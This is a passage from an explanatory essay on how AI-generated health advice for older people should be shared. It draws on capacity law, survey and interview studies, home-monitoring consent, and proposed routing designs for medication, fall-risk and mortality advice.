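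The answers depend partly on capacity, the legal term for a person's ability to make a particular decision when it arises. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, staff must presume that every adult has capacity. A person lacks it only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it, or communicate her choice. Staff must first try to help her decide, and they may not infer a lack of capacity from her age, a diagnosis of dementia or an unwise choice. A man with dementia may therefore be able to decide whether to go for a walk but not which of two blood thinners to take, and he may be able to make more decisions in the morning than in the evening.

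An older person's mental capacity has little bearing on whether they may be told about the AI. A nurse can tell a patient that the sensor by his bed calls her when he gets up, even if she has to tell him again the next day. His capacity does matter if she needs his consent to use the sensor.

People do not have to prove they have capacity before reading a letter about their own health. If someone cannot follow the advice, staff can explain it more simply or ask a person they trust to go through it with them. Even a person with full capacity may prefer not to see the advice.

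Capacity matters most when a person acts alone. A competent adult may refuse treatment, so the woman can stop her sleeping pill without anyone's permission, though stopping overnight would be unwise, but she cannot prescribe herself a replacement. Sending the advice to a professional instead of her leaves her free to stop, but makes her less likely to learn of a reason to stop or a safe way to do it. She may also have the capacity to choose a gradual reduction but lose track of which week she is in. A pharmacist can help by filling her pill box while leaving the decision to her.

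Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further than the English act. It gives people with disabilities, who can include people with dementia, legal capacity on an equal basis with others and obliges states to provide the support they need to use it. In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention called on governments to replace substituted decisions, which someone else makes for the person, with supported ones. If staff cannot find out what the person wants, the committee says they should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of her best interests. Many governments have not accepted this. English law still uses best interests, and the United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

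Article 12 does not mention AI, but it helps distinguish two ways a nurse can handle the proposal. The nurse supports the woman's decision by reading her the proposal, explaining withdrawal and asking what she wants, but makes the decision for her by dismissing the proposal without mentioning it.

### What older people say they want

Most people want to know when AI is involved in their care. In *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 2,021 American adults rated how true it was that being told about any use of AI in their own care mattered to them. While 62.7% answered "very true", only 4.8% answered "not at all true". The sample covered adults of all ages, but the average answers of any two age groups differed by at most 0.43 on the four-point scale, so even the least interested group must have averaged about 3, or "fairly true".

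People can want to know how AI is used in their care without wanting control over it. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils. On a scale from 1 to 5, they strongly agreed that all patients should be informed about how AI is used (4.48) but were nearly neutral on whether patients need a way to opt out (3.33). They firmly rejected letting AI make treatment decisions on its own (1.38). The group was small and highly educated, and council members are probably unusually interested in how hospitals work.

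Vordenberg, Nichols and colleagues (2024) ran a larger survey for *Investigating Older Adults’ Perceptions of AI Tools for Medication Decisions*. They asked 1,245 Americans aged 65 or over to imagine that they had taken a medicine for several years and had recently learned of a reason to stop. The medicines were low-dose aspirin, the heartburn drug ranitidine and the cholesterol drug simvastatin. Respondents rated how likely they would be to stop the medicine if each of five sources recommended it, from 1 (not at all likely) to 6 (extremely likely).

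Depending on the medicine, 60% to 69% were extremely likely to stop taking it if their primary care doctor recommended stopping, compared with 18% to 29% if a pharmacist did. For an AI that read their health record and advised them directly, the figure was about 10% to 17%. It rose only slightly, to between 15% and 23%, if the doctor approved the advice first.

The small effect of the doctor's approval is surprising, because a doctor who approves advice has in a sense given it. Perhaps participants expected the doctor to approve it without much thought. They also rated all five sources for each medicine, which may have led them to rank the sources. If older people discount approved advice this much, a nurse who agrees with a proposal should probably present it as her own recommendation and mention that a program suggested it.

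These figures count only the top of the scale, so they somewhat understate how willing people were to stop. For aspirin, 19% were extremely likely to stop on a pharmacist's advice, but 65% chose a score of 4 or higher. The survey also asked whether people would follow the advice, not whether they wanted to see it. Someone can want to read a recommendation and discuss it with their doctor without being ready to follow it.

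Sending all advice through doctors may suit some groups better than others. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black participants had about half the odds that white participants had of stopping on a doctor's advice, but somewhat higher odds of stopping on an AI's. People who were more confident with medical forms, a rough measure of health literacy, were less inclined to follow the AI. So the people most willing to act on advice directly from an AI may include some who would find it harder to spot a mistake.

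In smaller interview studies, older people's views varied widely. The participants in *Exploring Older Adults’ Perspectives and Acceptance of AI-Driven Health Technologies* expressed curiosity, scepticism and enthusiasm. Parchmann and colleagues held five focus groups in and around Ulm, Germany, with 30 people aged 65 or over. The groups discussed a planned system that would advise hospital staff on older surgical patients. Some participants trusted their doctors completely, needed no explanation and claimed a right not to know. Others wanted to enter missing data themselves and to be able to demand that staff use the system. A third, more sceptical group wanted to review the AI's results and to be able to refuse its use. Participants' technical knowledge made no major difference to these views.

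No single default will suit all of these people, so staff could ask each person at the start what she wants to be told, and ask again when her health changes. There is least evidence about the people who would find this question hardest to answer. Vordenberg's participants had a median age of 70 and completed an online survey, and Parchmann's team recruited partly through mailing lists for older people interested in education.

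### Consent to monitoring at home

In home care, people often have to consent to sensors before there is any advice to share. The National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026) examines how AI could help American home care workers and agencies with 40 tasks. It calls for explicit consent procedures, so that clients understand what data a device collects, how the company stores them and who can see them.

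Its examples show why this is difficult. One system, Sensi.AI, analyses sound in the homes of people with dementia for early signs of agitation, then sends a prompt and coaching to the care worker's phone. The person with dementia receives nothing and may not understand that the system is there. She may still be able to say whether she minds a microphone in her bedroom, and if she keeps unplugging it, staff should treat that as a refusal. Another product is a camera that alerts relatives to falls, which a daughter may install on behalf of a mother who is able to decide for herself.

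To give consent, a client also needs some idea of what she gets in return for giving up privacy. The Council found very few rigorous, independent evaluations of the tools it describes. The camera's maker claims 99.5% accuracy, but without an independent test, an agency cannot tell a client how many falls the camera would miss. The Council advises treating the output of such health monitoring as an additional source of information, "not the final authority". Following this advice protects the client from some false alarms, but does not ensure that she learns what the device has reported about her.

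Technology can also give people more say. Karen Herman, who heads the disability service provider Udac, told the Council that people with intellectual and developmental disabilities are often surrounded by authority figures, and that a robot can feel more neutral. Older people tired of their children's advice might feel the same about an app.

When the National Council on Aging (2026) released the full series in June, it listed weak consent safeguards and a loss of autonomy among the risks that home care providers report. An article in Generations, co-written by the Council's Nicole Howell, adds that the third report identifies a need for protection against excessive surveillance. According to *A New Era of Care*, a summary by the care provider association LeadingAge, that report draws on interviews and surveys of stakeholders, including support workers. The report is therefore better evidence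 of the sector's concerns than of what older clients would agree to.

### Designs that share the advice

The simplest shared design releases advice to the older person after a professional has reviewed it. The review needs a deadline, such as three working days. If the professional misses it, the advice goes to another reviewer or to the older person with a note that nobody has checked it. The older person should also be able to look up rejected advice and the reasons for rejecting it.

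In the earlier calculation, the selective reviewer's decisions were worth 430B per 1,000 recommendations if a wrong one does five times as much harm as a good one does good. That figure assumes that everything the reviewer approves takes effect, but a competent person may refuse. Under this design, if the reviewer passes on 630 good and 40 wrong recommendations and the older person rejects 40% of the good ones and 20% of the wrong ones as before, she follows 378 good and 32 wrong ones. This is worth 218B, compared with 140B if she decides without any review. Review still helps, but a delay that reduced the value by more than about 0.08B per recommendation would cancel the benefit. If a conversation with the reviewer halved the share of good advice that the older person rejects, the value would rise to 344B.

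The model counts every refusal of good advice as a loss, but a refusal is arguably not a loss if the woman understands the risk of falling and would still rather sleep.

A second design shows the advice to the nurse and the woman at the same time, with a different explanation for each. The nurse sees the guideline, the entries the program used and the doses. The woman sees the same proposal in plain words, with a request not to change her pills before the nurse has called. She may act on the advice before then, so this design suits advice that would do little harm if she did.

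In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues studied explanations in an app for people with chronic pain. A user describes a flare-up, and the app recommends, for instance, a mindfulness exercise. The researchers compared a text giving the reason for the recommendation, a chart showing which of the user's answers most influenced it, and a combination of the two. Each of 262 participants first saw either the text or the chart, and then the combination. Of those who started with the chart, 84% preferred the combination, compared with 74% of those who started with the text, so participants seem to have valued the addition of text more than the addition of a chart.

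These preferences are weak evidence that people understood the combination better. Everyone saw it last, and it did not score significantly higher for trust or transparency. The paper reports that participants found it more useful, but the average ratings suggest little difference overall: on a 100-point scale, they were 1.6 points higher among people who get less enjoyment from thinking and 3.9 points lower among those who get more. The study did not measure understanding, and Szymanski and colleagues cite earlier work in which lay users preferred explanations that they did worse with. They also recruited people for their chronic pain, not their age. Designers of messages for older people should therefore ask test users to say in their own words what the message tells them to do, instead of asking which version they like.

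A third design sends low-risk advice directly to the older person and the rest to staff. PROCare4Life's daily notices are similar to the direct part of this design. Risk depends on the person as well as the advice, so the program may send a harmless-looking exercise to someone who cannot do it safely. The program should also tell the older person when it has sent something to staff. A message such as "a suggestion about your medicines has gone to your nurse" lets her ask about it if nobody calls.

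Any of these designs can include a right to a second review, much like the right to contest that WHO calls for. This right is of little use to a patient who never learns that a nurse rejected a proposal, and the Australian figures suggest that few people will use it even when they do know. Parchmann's participants also noted that if the second doctor consults the same software, the patient may receive the same opinion twice. The second reviewer should therefore examine the patient and reach a view before opening the program.

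### Choosing a route for four kinds of advice

The suitable design depends on how much harm wrong advice could do, whether that harm can be reversed, how soon someone must act, and whether someone needs to examine the person first. The table applies these criteria to four items for an older person who lives at home and has capacity to make the decisions involved.

| Item | Severity if wrong | Reversibility | Urgency | Need for examination | Route |
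|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion to take a daily walk | Low for a steady walker, high for someone who falls easily | She can stop at any time, but may not recover fully from a broken hip | Low | Once, to check that she walks safely | Direct, after that check |
| Fall-risk score | Moderate: needless fear and restrictions, or false reassurance | Mostly reversible | Days; hours after a sudden change | Yes, of her walking, blood pressure and medicines | Shared at once, with a visit from the nurse |
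| Change to a prescribed medicine | Moderate to high | Partly; withdrawal or a missed dose can do lasting harm | Usually days or weeks; hours for a dangerous interaction | Yes, with a check of the records | Released after review, with a deadline; urgent cases go to a clinician who phones her |
| Estimate of her risk of dying within a year | High: distress, or treatment that doctors no longer offer | She cannot unlearn it | Usually low | Yes, although no examination can settle it | Professional first, who asks whether she wants to hear it |

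Reasonable people would assign some of these differently. Someone impressed by the EMPOWER trial could put advice about sleeping pills on the direct route if it came with a schedule for gradually reducing the dose. Others would send even the walking suggestion through a physiotherapist if the woman had fallen in the past year.

The fall-risk score is contentious because it affects an older woman's freedom. A relative might want staff to see it first, in case a high score frightens her into staying in her chair. She might reply that she needs to see it before others do, because they will use it to argue for a bed alarm or a move to a nursing home.

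People will probably disagree most about the mortality estimate. An estimate of 30% means that about 30 of 100 similar people will die within the year, but the program cannot determine whether the patient is one of them. Some people want the number so they can settle their affairs or decline a hard operation, while others would find that it spoils the time they have left. The case for withholding the estimate until the patient asks is much weaker if doctors use it to decide what to offer her, because she cannot object to its influence on her care if she doesn't know about it. Parchmann's participants feared that a patient's age and the cost of the extra lifetime gained could influence treatment suggestions, and WHO warns that software which ranks patients by expected years of life can be inherently ageist.

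Designers usually settle such questions alone. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) criticises this practice in recommender systems generally, where users mostly evaluate what designers have already devised. It argues that the people affected should help set a system's goals as full co-designers. The argument rests on fairness and on what designers may overlook, not on evidence that co-designed systems are safer. A nursing home could apply the idea at little cost by asking residents and relatives to fill in such a table before it buys the software. Their answers could serve as defaults that each resident may change, so a retired pharmacist could choose to see her own mortality estimate even if her neighbour prefers not to see hers.
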